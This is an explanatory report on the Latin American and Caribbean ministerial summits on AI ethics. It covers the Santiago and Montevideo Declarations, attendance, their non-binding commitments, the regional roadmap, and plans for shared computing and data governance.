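# The Latin American and Caribbean ministerial summits on AI ethics and their Santiago and Montevideo Declarations

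## What are these summits, and which countries took part?

At the Latin American and Caribbean ministerial summits on the ethics of artificial intelligence, governments of the region try to agree on a common approach to governing AI. Chile hosted the first summit in Santiago on 23 and 24 October 2023, and Uruguay hosted the second in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and CAF (the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean) sponsor the summits. In Santiago, the governments issued the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), or Santiago Declaration, and set up a Working Group of national representatives to continue the process between summits. In Montevideo, they issued the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) and approved a roadmap of joint work. A third summit followed in Santo Domingo in June 2026, according to the *Santo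 Domingo Declaration* (2026) entry in the AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

Each of the first two gatherings combined a public forum with a meeting of governments. According to the Montevideo programme, which CAF published as *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, officials shared the first day's panels with people from Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce and other companies. On the second morning, the governments presented their national priorities and discussed the roadmap, then had fifteen minutes to approve the declaration and choose the next host. Such a short slot suggests that the delegations had already agreed on the wording.

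### The UNESCO Recommendation and the bank

The summits take their principles from the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The OECD's entry on the *Declaración de Santiago* describes the Recommendation as a voluntary global framework of values, principles and policy actions for the whole life cycle of an AI system. Its principles include proportionality (using no more AI than a legitimate aim requires), fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability.

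UNESCO built two tools to turn these principles into practice. The first is the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which measures how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. A national team completes a long questionnaire on the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, and the answers form the basis of a report with recommendations. In September 2024, UNESCO reported that more than 60 countries were using the method. Mexico had finished its assessment, and Brazil was still working on its own. Uruguay presented its report at the Montevideo summit. The method depends on the statistics a country can supply. UNESCO reported in October 2024 that participants at a workshop in Antigua and Barbuda to check the country's draft results named access to quantitative data as a key challenge.

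Officials or developers use the second tool, the ethical impact assessment, to examine a single AI system rather than a whole country. They answer questions about whom the system might harm and how, ideally before anyone buys or deploys it. The ministers in Santiago named both tools. A year later, in Montevideo, they mentioned only the readiness assessment and expressed interest in carrying it out in every country of the region to reach a regional diagnosis.

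CAF is a development bank that belongs mostly to governments of the region and lends to states and companies. Its initials come from its original name, Corporación Andina de Fomento (Andean Development Corporation). Its executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, explained in Santiago why the bank was involved, in remarks reported in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). He called AI a tool for economic and social development and for closing gaps in education, work and digital access. He said CAF would help the region act as a bloc while managing the risks for countries at very different stages of digital development.

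These public reasons fit with work the bank already does. The Santiago ministers credited CAF with helping countries, on request, to design national AI policies, and the Montevideo ministers praised its practical guide on the subject. CAF also supports AI projects directly. Chile's Ministry of Science reports an April 2025 agreement with the bank and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence to develop LatamGPT, a language model trained on data from the region. In the summit process, UNESCO supplies the norm and the methods, and UNESCO and CAF together serve as the Working Group's technical secretariat. The Montevideo Declaration mentions their commitment to provide technical and financial assistance but gives no amount.

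### Where the process came from

In May 2022, before the first summit, Díaz-Granados and Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's senior official for the social and human sciences, signed a letter of intent to put the Recommendation into effect in the region. CAF (2022) announced that the two sponsors had pledged to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments, which would develop methods, guidelines and training. In Santiago, the governments took up a version of this idea and gave their Working Group the task of preparing an intergovernmental AI council. The Montevideo text no longer mentions this council.

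Chile's more immediate reason for calling the meeting was that its science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, expected a United Nations proposal on AI governance by December 2023 and wanted the region to enter that discussion as a bloc. She told reporters that Latin America had not been part of such conversations before. The ministers likewise wrote in their declaration that developing countries had been absent from, or poorly represented in, the bodies that coordinate global technology governance.

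Some of the declaration's ideas came from researchers. From 6 to 10 March 2023, the University of the Republic in Montevideo hosted Khipu, a Latin American meeting on AI research. At the closing ceremony, participants presented their own statement, the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact in Latin America. More than 200 of them wrote and signed it, according to the organisers' report, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (KHIPU, 2025). Inria Chile, the Chilean branch of a French research institute, had put the number at more than 100, probably from an earlier count.

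The Santiago ministers cite this statement in two footnotes. The first is attached to a passage about who should build AI for the region. The researchers had asked that Latin Americans help to study and build the technology, rather than serve only as "mere producers of raw data or manual annotations". Annotation means labelling data by hand so that a model can learn from it. The ministers kept the phrase almost word for word, noting that such work has low added value. They also added the qualification that creating AI should take account of national and regional priorities and capacities.

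The ministers changed the second borrowed passage more. The researchers' statement, as Fundación Vía Libre (2023) reported, called for risk assessment to be a fundamental part of putting AI into use, with instruments to detect and prevent the reinforcement of stereotypes or the deepening of inequality. The ministers used the words about stereotypes and inequality in a paragraph praising international human rights law and the UNESCO Recommendation as a framework for correcting AI's harms. There, the words describe a merit of the framework rather than something asked of anyone deploying AI.

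Two other demands that KHIPU's organisers highlight have no footnote in the Santiago Declaration. The researchers wanted productivity gains from AI to bring better working conditions, while the ministers prioritised monitoring AI's effects on workers and considering protection where justified. The researchers also called for stronger sovereignty over strategic and regulatory questions. In Santiago the ministers wrote instead of autonomy and independence in decision-making, and they did not use the word "sovereignty" until the Montevideo Declaration.

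### Which governments attended

Neither declaration names the countries that took part. The Santiago text refers only to "signatory countries" and the Montevideo text to the countries "gathered" at the summit, so the lists below come from other sources, which do not fully agree.

The best evidence of who attended the Santiago summit comes from the Chilean government. On the opening day, its science ministry listed 18 countries as present in a press release reprinted by Mediabanco (2023). The delegations were to negotiate that afternoon and sign the next day at La Moneda, the presidential palace. *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published afterwards by the government's investment agency, InvestChile, lists those 18 countries plus Cuba and Ecuador. Radio Nuevo Mundo named the same 20 as signatories. It is unclear whether Cuba and Ecuador arrived late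 or the first list omitted them.

Some sources give higher figures. *Keynoting the first Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a speaker's account of the forum, reports participants from 23 countries, but this number includes companies, nonprofits and universities as well as governments. The science ministry's end-of-term report of March 2026 mentions authorities from 24 countries without naming the countries, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier lists. Twenty governments may have signed while four more only attended, though the ministry does not make that distinction.

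The record of participants is thinner for Montevideo. The OECD names 15 countries in its overview of *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*. CAF's programme also lists government speakers from 15 countries, but it includes Argentina and Guyana instead of Cuba and Curaçao. A programme is weaker evidence than a record of attendance, because speakers can cancel and panellists may lack the authority to approve a declaration. Guyana's speaker, for instance, was a director of recruitment at the education ministry, whose panel on work came after the text was approved. The Dominican outlet Diario Digital reported 20 participating countries in *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional*, but did not name them.

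| | Santiago, October 2023 | Montevideo, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South America, except Guyana and Suriname | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay, Venezuela | Argentina*, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay |
| Mexico and Central America | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico | El Salvador, Honduras, Mexico, Panama |
| Caribbean, with Guyana and Suriname | Cuba, Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname | Cuba, Curaçao, Dominican Republic, Guyana*, Jamaica |
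| Countries named | 20 (InvestChile) | 15 (OECD), or 17 with those marked * |
| Other totals | 18 on the opening day (Mediabanco); 24 (Chile's Ministry of Science) | 20 (Diario Digital) |

*\* Only in the advance programme (CAF).*

Six countries on the Santiago list appear in neither source for Montevideo: Costa Rica, Guatemala, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname and Venezuela. If Diario Digital's total is right, at least three governments missing from both sources attended, so a gap in the table does not prove that a country stayed away, let alone that it had turned against the process. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Haiti appear on no list for either summit.

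Although the Montevideo summit was called ministerial, Chile's Etcheverry was the only serving minister among the government speakers listed in its programme. Uruguay's vice-president gave the welcome, and most other countries sent vice-ministers, undersecretaries or heads of agencies. More ministers may have joined the closed dialogue on the second morning, whose participants the programme doesn't list.

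Few Caribbean countries took part. *An A.I. Policy Roadmap for the Caribbean* (2022) lists the 20 states and territories that UNESCO's Caribbean office serves, most of them English-speaking. Four of the 20 were in Santiago: Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname. Jamaica and Curaçao are on record at Montevideo, and Guyana probably attended too. Jamaica is the only one of the 20 on record at both summits, while larger members of the group such as Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados and the Bahamas are on record at neither. Some countries missing from the summits still used UNESCO's tools. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, appears on none of the lists, but its readiness assessment was under way at the time of the Montevideo meeting.

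### The Cartagena meeting, and other texts with the same names

Between the two summits, Colombia held a separate ministerial meeting in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024, which was related to the summits but not part of the series. The OECD lists its outcome among UNESCO's initiatives but notes that it was not a formal UNESCO summit declaration (*Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems*, 2026). The governments discussed AI governance, AI education and the conditions for building AI industries. They also had in mind the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement due for adoption that September.

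The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) names its 17 participants in the first paragraph, unlike the summit texts. They were Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay. They endorsed the process begun in Santiago and its Working Group, and expected the Montevideo summit to consolidate their efforts. Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph thanking international organisations, including CAF, because some of them do not represent every country in the region. Three of these countries, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Suriname, do not appear in the Montevideo sources. Adding them to the 17 countries in the table would match Diario Digital's count of 20, but no source confirms that they attended the Montevideo summit.

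Several unrelated documents share the titles of the summits' declarations. The researchers' Montevideo Declaration of March 2023 is the easiest to confuse with the governments' text, since both concern AI. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region (CEPAL in Spanish), runs a separate conference on the information society, which adopted a Montevideo Declaration in November 2022 and a *Santiago Declaration* (2024) on 8 November 2024, a month after the second AI summit. Members of parliament also have a Montevideo Declaration, from a regional summit on digital governance whose summary the Internet Governance Forum (2026) published. In December 2024, ministers responsible for higher education met in Montevideo and adopted another declaration under UNESCO's auspices, which UNESCO's *Declaration adopted to transform higher education in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024) describes.

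## What did governments commit themselves to on AI governance?

### What the ministers agreed in Santiago

The ministers promised little on AI policy in the Santiago Declaration. They set out their beliefs about AI in fourteen opening paragraphs and what governments should do about it in eleven proclamations. The few decisions at the end dealt almost entirely with how the governments would continue to meet. The ministers often wrote more firmly in the opening paragraphs than in the proclamations.

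The gap between what the ministers call for and what they commit to is clearest on law. In the opening paragraphs, they describe states as the privileged actors for regulating technology and say states must take concrete action to widen AI's benefits and reduce its risks. They also stress the demand for legal rules founded on human rights. In the second proclamation, however, the countries agree only to begin analysing whether they need new legal frameworks. They set no deadline for the analysis and do not decide who will carry it out.

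The same proclamation mentions "ex ante" regulation, meaning rules that apply before a system does harm, such as a compulsory assessment before anyone uses it. The ministers mention such rules only as something for the analysis to weigh against the aim of encouraging innovation in the region. A government could therefore meet the commitment by carrying out the analysis, even if it then passed no law.

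The ministers went further on national policies. In the first proclamation, they wrote that AI's opportunities and risks require states to promote policies, plans and strategies, and to set up effective national institutions with a human rights approach. Countries "will take into account" UNESCO's principles and its two assessment tools, and will encourage other groups to help design the policies. Taking principles into account is a weaker promise than applying them, and the ministers did not specify what a national policy must contain.

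The text refers to human rights throughout rather than in a separate proclamation. The ministers affirm that people have the same rights online as offline, and that companies, public bodies and research institutions share the duty to respect them. They call due diligence (looking for a system's harmful effects and then preventing or repairing them) a minimum ethical framework, but one that follows domestic law. A company's duties would therefore depend on national legislation, of which there was very little. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, counted only one AI law passed in the region, which Peru adopted in July 2023, and civil society groups had criticised it for lacking concrete measures.

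Most of the other proclamations are weaker still. The ministers wanted AI's effects on workers to be monitored, to help prevent deeper unemployment and exclusion among young and vulnerable people, but they gave nobody the job. They considered it "positive" to improve the governance, quality and representativeness of training data, and "advisable" to promote shared computing capacity. They called education and investment "fundamental" and said countries "should" gather more evidence on how AI affects society. Chile's immediate reason for calling the meeting was to coordinate regional positions, but the ministers wrote only that countries could benefit from such positions. They did not agree, for example, to consult one another before a United Nations negotiation.

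The decisions are more concrete. The governments approved a Working Group "with a view to" forming an intergovernmental AI council for the region. They elected Chile to lead it and asked Chile to call a working meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country also committed itself to naming one official, called a focal point, to represent it in the group. The countries don't use the word "commit" of themselves anywhere else in the proclamations or decisions. They also decided to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

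The council was the most ambitious idea in the declaration, but also one of the vaguest. The ministers placed it within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation and wanted it to strengthen the region's capacities. They gave it no powers, voting rules, budget or starting date. It could have become a forum where ministers compare experiences, or an organisation with its own staff that adopts common standards. The regional council that CAF and UNESCO had proposed in 2022 was closer to a forum.

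### What changed in Montevideo

A year later, the governments left proclamations out of the Montevideo Declaration, which consists of a preamble and eight resolutions. In the resolutions, they approved the first roadmap, made the Working Group "a space for permanent dialogue", and made the ministerial summit annual. They also asked the group to write its own terms of reference, which suggests that it had worked without any for its first year.

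While thanking Chile, the governments also entrusted Uruguay with continuing the Working Group's work. While acknowledging the focal points, they called for coordination "where appropriate" with two older regional arrangements: eLAC, a digital agenda under the UN's regional economic commission, and Red GEALC, a network of e-government agencies. There was a real risk of overlap. CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) records that eLAC already had its own group for technical debate on AI policy and that Chile's science ministry was one of its coordinators. Chile was leading the Working Group at the same time.

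The governments had planned the Working Group as a step towards the intergovernmental council, but in Montevideo they made the group permanent and left the council out. They neither cancelled the earlier plan nor explained the change. They may have wanted to avoid creating another body alongside eLAC and Red GEALC, since they mention duplication of efforts in the preamble. Some may also have been reluctant to create an institution that could pressure them. In June 2026, the governments again confirmed the Working Group as a permanent coordinating body, and the OECD's summary of their text mentions no council.

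The *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) adds a paragraph on national policy that gives some support to the idea that governments were reluctant. It emphasises each country's power (*potestad* in the Spanish, which has the sense of legal authority) to set its policies according to its own interests, priorities and circumstances, "without ignoring" regional and global governance. The Santiago Declaration mentioned national priorities and domestic law only in passing.

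In the same preamble, the governments call the roadmap an instrument to strengthen "the digital sovereignty of our region", but they do not define the term. It is hard to reconcile with the paragraph on national power, because a region can act as a sovereign only if its members give up some freedom to act separately. The term most likely means less dependence on foreign technology, with each government still making its own rules. Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, pointed out in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that the term is missing from the later Santo Domingo Declaration.

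### The first roadmap

The governments put most of their practical plans into the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), which has five lines of action and eleven products. The published version is dated 2 October 2024, the day before the summit opened, so the focal points had evidently finished it in advance.

| Line of action | Product | Planned output |
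|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | 1.1 Governance models and regulation | Map of the region's AI rules and governance mechanisms |
| | 1.2 Methodology for regulatory proposals | Method for drafting rules and supervising compliance, plus annual reports |
| | 1.3 Coordination on disinformation | Working subgroup of national institutions |
| Skills and the future of work | 2.1 AI literacy framework | Reference framework of skills for national literacy plans |
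| | 2.2 AI for leaders and decision makers | Workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | 3.1 Women in AI | Regional exchange of experience and a guide for policymakers |
| | 3.2 Racism and discrimination in public security | Study of bias in AI used for public safety |
| Environment, sustainability and climate change | 4.1 Disaster risks and environmental protection | Guide to useful applications of AI |
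| | 4.2 Environmental risks of AI | Study of water use, electricity and emissions |
| Infrastructure | 5.1 Demand for high-performance computing | Regional study |
| | 5.2 Data governance for training algorithms | Guidelines for national policies |

Four of these products are studies. Five are guides, methods or frameworks for governments to use, and the other two are a series of workshops and a subgroup. None is a common rule that governments would have to adopt.

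The three governance products address the question the ministers left open in Santiago. Product 1.1 is a survey of the region's existing AI rules, how they have changed and the mechanisms that go with them. It is meant to inform regional discussions and later roadmaps. Product 1.2 is a method that governments could follow to draft their own AI rules and decide how to check compliance, with optional help from UNESCO and CAF. It also includes annual reports on how countries are using UNESCO's readiness assessment and ethical impact assessment.

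A country preparing an AI bill could use the map to see what its neighbours had done and the method to draft its own version. The roadmap would not require its law to match theirs. The governments wrote of "interoperability" between initiatives and of convergence where appropriate, but they did not undertake to harmonise their laws. Muñoz (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial*, gives a generous reading by listing regional harmonisation of rules among the principles of the Santiago and Montevideo Declarations.

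For product 1.3, the Working Group was to bring together the national institutions that deal with disinformation. These institutions would exchange good practices and develop joint measures against false content that AI amplifies, with particular attention to elections. This is the only governance product under which governments would act together, though it gives the subgroup no authority over platforms or its own members.

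The roadmap covers twelve months, except for the data guidelines in product 5.2, which the drafters expected to take longer. Many details were still missing when the governments approved it. They planned to propose subgroups for the lines of action and then agree on a timeline that set out each product's scope, intermediate milestones and the parties involved. The drafters had chosen the products partly based on feasibility and available technical assistance, so the list reflects what the sponsors could support as well as what the governments wanted.

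The Working Group checks progress "biannually", which Muñoz takes to mean every six months. It also reviews the roadmap and presents the result to the next summit for endorsement. In effect, the governments monitor themselves, because the same group leads the work and judges its progress. The roadmap includes a general aim to publicise its activities and a plan to publish national AI policies in UNESCO's online observatory, but no specific duty to publish the progress reviews.

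### Legal status

Neither declaration has a clause on its own legal status, so a lawyer would have to judge it from the wording and context. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, drew up guidelines for doing this for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, an advisory body of the Organization of American States. He defines a treaty as a written agreement governed by international law, and a political commitment as an agreement with only political or moral force. Some states, including Chile, distinguish the two by the parties' intentions, while others rely on the document's subject, text and context.

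Under both tests, the declarations are almost certainly political commitments rather than treaties. Hollis lists "declaration" among the titles typical of political commitments. The declarations have none of the features he associates with treaties, such as clauses on entry into force, accession, withdrawal and compulsory settlement of disputes. They do use two verbs from his list for treaties. In Santiago the countries "agree" to begin an analysis, and in Montevideo they "undertake" to continue working on the roadmap's priorities. But Hollis warns that no particular wording turns a text into a treaty, and that drafters can soften even a strong verb by attaching it to a vague task. Beginning an analysis and continuing to work are both vague tasks.

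More basically, Hollis holds that any agreement, binding or not, requires the participants to commit themselves to some future behaviour. Much of the Santiago Declaration does not do this. For example, when ministers describe better data governance as positive, they express a shared opinion without promising anything. The political commitments are mainly in the decisions, and later in the roadmap.

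A government that ignores these texts therefore breaks no treaty and faces no penalty. It owes no money either, since neither the declarations nor the roadmap contains a budget. For example, the governments promised annual summits, but the next one took place twenty months after Montevideo, and no country had legal grounds to object. A commitment could gain legal force if a government wrote it into national law or a later treaty, but as Hollis points out, this would normally take a further political decision.

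### Arguments over soft agreements

The main argument for agreements of this kind is that the region's countries are too unequal to take on the same obligations. Muñoz, a former chief information officer of Colombia's government, notes that the region lacks specialised bodies to supervise AI, and that countries often lack the staff and money to assess high-risk systems. He recommends building this capacity before adopting complex rules. A legal duty to audit AI systems would achieve little in a country where no one can carry out the audits.

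A report from the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) concludes that the most feasible areas for cooperation in the near future are capacity-building, incident reporting and shared risk taxonomies, which are common lists of the kinds of harm AI can cause. These help countries develop a shared language and prepare for stronger governance without disclosing sensitive technical details. The first roadmap does well on capacity-building, with its workshops and guides, but has no product on incident reporting or risk taxonomies.

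Non-binding texts can also be a first step towards binding ones. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument. The comparison is limited, because the African Union is a standing organisation of 55 countries whose Executive Council endorsed the strategy. The Latin American and Caribbean summits have no such organisation behind them, and the governments stopped mentioning the council that might have become one. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) shares Muñoz's concern about weak institutions but also warns that fragmented national rules could let companies exploit the differences between jurisdictions. A map and a drafting method would not prevent this. The commentary proposes a regional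 AI governance network modelled on the Pan American Health Organization.

Levy Daniel, a researcher at the University of San Andrés in Argentina, says the regional initiatives could raise awareness and lead to common definitions. But she argues against relying on them, because they have no mechanism to make countries follow their principles and a new administration can disregard what the last one signed. She adds that governments want different things. Brazil, for example, seemed to favour regulation, while Argentina was discouraging it to attract investors. She considers the roadmap more practical than the declarations, but notes that it does not address AI safety.

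Argentina's record supports part of her argument. It took part in the Santiago summit in October 2023, less than two months before a change of government, and the new government still joined the Cartagena Declaration in August 2024. In November 2026, however, Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from a declaration on AI that the other Ibero-American countries supported, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). Soft wording can keep reluctant governments involved for a while without guaranteeing that they will stay.

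Some civil society groups want binding law. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a position paper with contributions from 30 organisations and academic institutions, calls for binding international instruments and for countries to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It also calls for civil society participation to become a binding condition of AI governance. It still lists the regional roadmap and the three declarations among the region's strengths.

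A binding regional treaty would probably have attracted fewer governments, given how much Brazil and Argentina disagree. The lack of detail is harder to defend, because governments can set deadlines, name a lead country for each task and publish progress reports without a treaty. In Santiago, they asked Chile to call a meeting by the middle of 2024, so anyone could check whether it happened. They left such details to the Working Group for most of the eleven products they approved in Montevideo.

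## What did they agree on shared computing and data?

Shared computing would cost more than almost anything else on the summits' agenda. A small staff can write guidelines, but a computing centre needs a building, a large supply of electricity, specialists and processors that go out of date within a few years. Governments have raised the subject at all three summits, but neither the Santiago Declaration nor the first roadmap commits money or machines to it, and the OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo Declaration mentions no such commitment. The sponsors' general promise of financial support sets nothing aside for computing.

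### From one sentence to a series of studies

The Santiago Declaration has one sentence on shared computing, in proclamation 11, where the ministers called it advisable to promote ways of collaborating and the shared use of infrastructure and computing capacity for AI. They didn't say whose machines other countries might use, who would decide on access or who would pay. They went slightly further on data in proclamation 10, where they favoured promoting and investing in ways to exchange data safely, fairly, legally and ethically, but they didn't say who would invest.

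The Cartagena Declaration of August 2024 added little. In it, governments reaffirmed that they would encourage exchanges of knowledge and other resources they could make available under their own laws, which might include infrastructure and computing capacity. A country could sign it without agreeing to share any computing time.

Two months later, the first roadmap argued more fully for acting. It reported that the region's internet access and download speeds had improved but that significant gaps in computing capacity remained. It cited the 2023 Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, which found weak investment, little use of cloud computing (processors rented over the internet) and few computing centres. The roadmap concluded that it was vitally important for countries to develop high-performance computing (HPC), which uses large clusters of processors working together on one problem.

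The drafters then proposed a study, product 5.1, to estimate current and potential demand for HPC, identify existing regional initiatives, work out what would make sharing possible, and set out options for financing and joint use. Starting with demand is sensible because a centre for weather forecasting may need different equipment from one that trains language models, and a government that guesses wrong can end up with an expensive machine that few people use. The study would only list ways to pay for a shared centre, so the governments would still have to choose one.

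It is unclear whether anyone finished this study. According to the OECD, the governments in Santo Domingo credited the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments, but the OECD's summary doesn't list a computing study among them. ECLAC presented a report on HPC and opportunities for cooperation at its own ministerial conference in December 2026 (24 Horas, *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA*, 2026), but its announcement doesn't connect the report with product 5.1.

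Product 5.2 is a set of guidelines to help countries write policies on the data used to train algorithms, with strict respect for human rights, privacy, intellectual property and copyright. The drafters allowed more than twelve months for this work. They gave no reason, but the subject involves several areas of law, and each country has its own rules in all of them.

For 2026-2027, the OECD lists a regional data infrastructure standard, along with studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes. A data sandbox is usually a controlled environment where approved people can work with sensitive data under supervision but can't take copies away. On computing, governments first called sharing advisable, then planned a study, and then planned more studies and workshops. They have moved a little further on data, because countries could adopt a standard.

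### How much computing the region has

Brazil owns most of the region's large-scale computing, which is why its neighbours might want to share and why sharing is hard to arrange. The best-known figures come from a later edition of the same index, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), which compared 19 countries for ECLAC and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. The index's web page on infrastructure, data and talent, *Enabling Factors*, lists more than 121,000 teraflops of high-performance computing capacity for Brazil, 8,582 for Argentina and 7,235 for Mexico.

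One teraflops is a trillion floating-point operations per second, each a single addition or multiplication in a scientific calculation. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens would need about 420 billion trillion operations.

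| | HPC capacity (teraflops) | Share of the three countries' total | Days to train the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 121,000 | 88.4% | 40 |
| Argentina | 8,582 | 6.3% | 566 |
| Mexico | 7,235 | 5.3% | 672 |
| All three | 136,817 | 100% | 36 |

*Capacity from ILIA; shares and days calculated from it.*

The days are useful only for comparing countries. They are calculated as if every processor worked at full speed on one project, which never happens. On the other hand, AI training often uses less precise arithmetic that runs faster on the same chips. The last row is also too optimistic, because the processors in a training run constantly exchange results, and links between countries would slow them down. Sharing usually means researchers in one country get time on a machine in another.

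Even so, the table shows that sharing would help Mexico far more than Brazil. With access to Brazil's machines, a Mexican team could cut nearly two years of work to about six weeks. Brazil would save only four or five days by adding all of Argentina's and Mexico's machines. It would probably need some other reason to share, such as payment or access to its neighbours' data.

ILIA says that Brazil has more than 90% of the regional total, but the figures in its table put the share at about 88% at most. Argentina and Mexico together have 15,817 teraflops, so Brazil would need at least 142,353 to reach 90%, and any capacity in other countries would lower its share further. According to another page of the index, Brazil has 17 times the capacity of the country with the lowest figure. Brazil's total is almost exactly 17 times Mexico's, which suggests that the index covers only three countries.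 But the same page says that more than half of the region lacks high-performance infrastructure, while a count of three would mean that 16 of the 19 countries lack it. Perhaps the index includes only the largest machines and leaves out smaller university clusters. The error in Brazil's share is small and doesn't affect its lead.

Developers train most AI models on graphics processors, or GPUs, because these chips carry out many simple calculations at once. The 2025 index found that countries were more equal in GPU capacity per person, with better prospects for Uruguay, Costa Rica and Colombia. This helps students and small research groups, who can do useful work on a few GPUs. It matters less for training a large model, which takes the same number of operations however small the country's population is.

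Even the GPU figures look less equal in the 2026 edition. According to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), Brazil has 87.7% of the region's GPU processing and 92% of its total capacity, while Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026) adds that Argentina leads in computing on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. These claims can't all refer to shares of the same total, because Brazil's overall share could not be higher than its GPU share if another country led in CPUs. The index's compilers must have measured different things or ranked CPUs another way, such as per person. They also widened their measurement of computing in 2026, so a comparison with the previous year would show little about what countries had bought.

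### What a data standard could change

The region's problem with data is different, because governments already hold a great deal of it. In the 2025 index, the average score for data rose from 35.7 to 47.73 points as countries improved their technical capacity and rules. The score for availability, which measures how much data people can get, stagnated in several countries. Chile led with 66 points and Mexico followed with 56.33, but 15 of the 19 countries stayed below 50. ILIA warns that differences between national rules prevent countries from building data systems that work together.

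A regional standard could help with those differences. Suppose health ministries in two countries want to train a model on hospital records. If their hospitals use different codes for the same disease, someone has to translate one set before training the model on both. A standard could settle the codes, the file formats and how users request access, but it would not make either ministry release any records.

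A sandbox would better accommodate that reluctance. The two ministries could keep the records on their own computers, let approved researchers run programs there, and check the results before releasing them. This would also suit countries whose privacy laws restrict sending personal data abroad. However, someone has to pay for the computers and supervise the researchers. A trained model can also sometimes reveal details of the records it learned from, so the ministries would have to check the results thoroughly. Studies and workshops can prepare officials for this work, but the ministries would still need to agree to open their data to researchers.

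### Cooperation outside the declarations

Some cooperation already exists without the summits, most clearly on Latam-GPT, the regional language model that CAF supports. Soto and colleagues call it the region's first large open language model, which others can download and adapt, and say it would have been impossible without cooperation across borders. Their judgement is not independent, because the Chilean centre that develops the model also helps produce the index. But the project shows that institutions can work together on data and a model before their governments agree on a shared computing centre.

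Latam-GPT is connected to the summits mainly through its backers, CAF and Chile's science ministry. Neither the Santiago Declaration nor the first roadmap mentions Latam-GPT, so the model shouldn't be counted as a result of either. CAF's agreement is also for a language model, not for a computing centre that researchers from any country could use.

Universities and research centres have their own network, SCALAC, which helps academic computing centres in Latin America and the Caribbean share resources and expertise. Its president and general coordinator are listed as contributors to the 2025 index. SCALAC is an obvious example of the existing initiatives that product 5.1 was supposed to identify, although the roadmap doesn't name it. Academic networks have technical experience that a group of ministries lacks, but they can only share the machines their members have bought.

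ECLAC's digital agenda may offer a better route to government money. On 2 December 2026, countries meeting in São Paulo adopted a new version, eLAC2028, whose 36 objectives include improving the conditions for building AI infrastructure. Rodríguez (2026), in *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital*, reports that 24 countries approved it and that Brazil now holds the presidency. Brazil has most of the region's computing, and as president it would be well placed to propose terms for sharing it. Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division of productive development, told the news agency EFE that the region could cooperate more on joint computing networks and that Latin America did not need to take part in every stage of the AI industry.

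### Shared centres, national centres and rented capacity

A national centre gives a government the most control. Officials can decide which projects come first, keep sensitive records in the country and train local engineers on the machines. But a centre is hard to fund, and only Brazil and Colombia have a budget to carry out their national AI strategies, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). Other governments might pay for a computer from a science or university budget, but a small country could easily spend a lot on a machine that is too small for large models and sits idle for much of the year.

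Renting from a cloud company avoids the idle time, because the customer pays only for the hours it uses. It also gives a country access to recent chips without building anything. The main drawbacks are continuing bills, often in dollars, and dependence on foreign suppliers. Llinás recommends buying from several suppliers to limit that dependence. The 2025 index favours wider access to cloud services, alongside more GPUs and regional consortia. Its compilers thank Google and Amazon Web Services, two of the largest sellers of cloud computing, as "key allies". Both companies would benefit from wider access to cloud services, though the advice may still be right.

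Private data centres do not solve the problem. Soto and colleagues count nearly $200 million of public investment in data centres, compared with more than $8 billion that private companies have announced for the next decade. A company can build a large data centre in Chile or Brazil and sell all of its capacity to customers elsewhere. Llinás warned against this, saying that countries should do more than provide the land and should have some say over how the data is managed.

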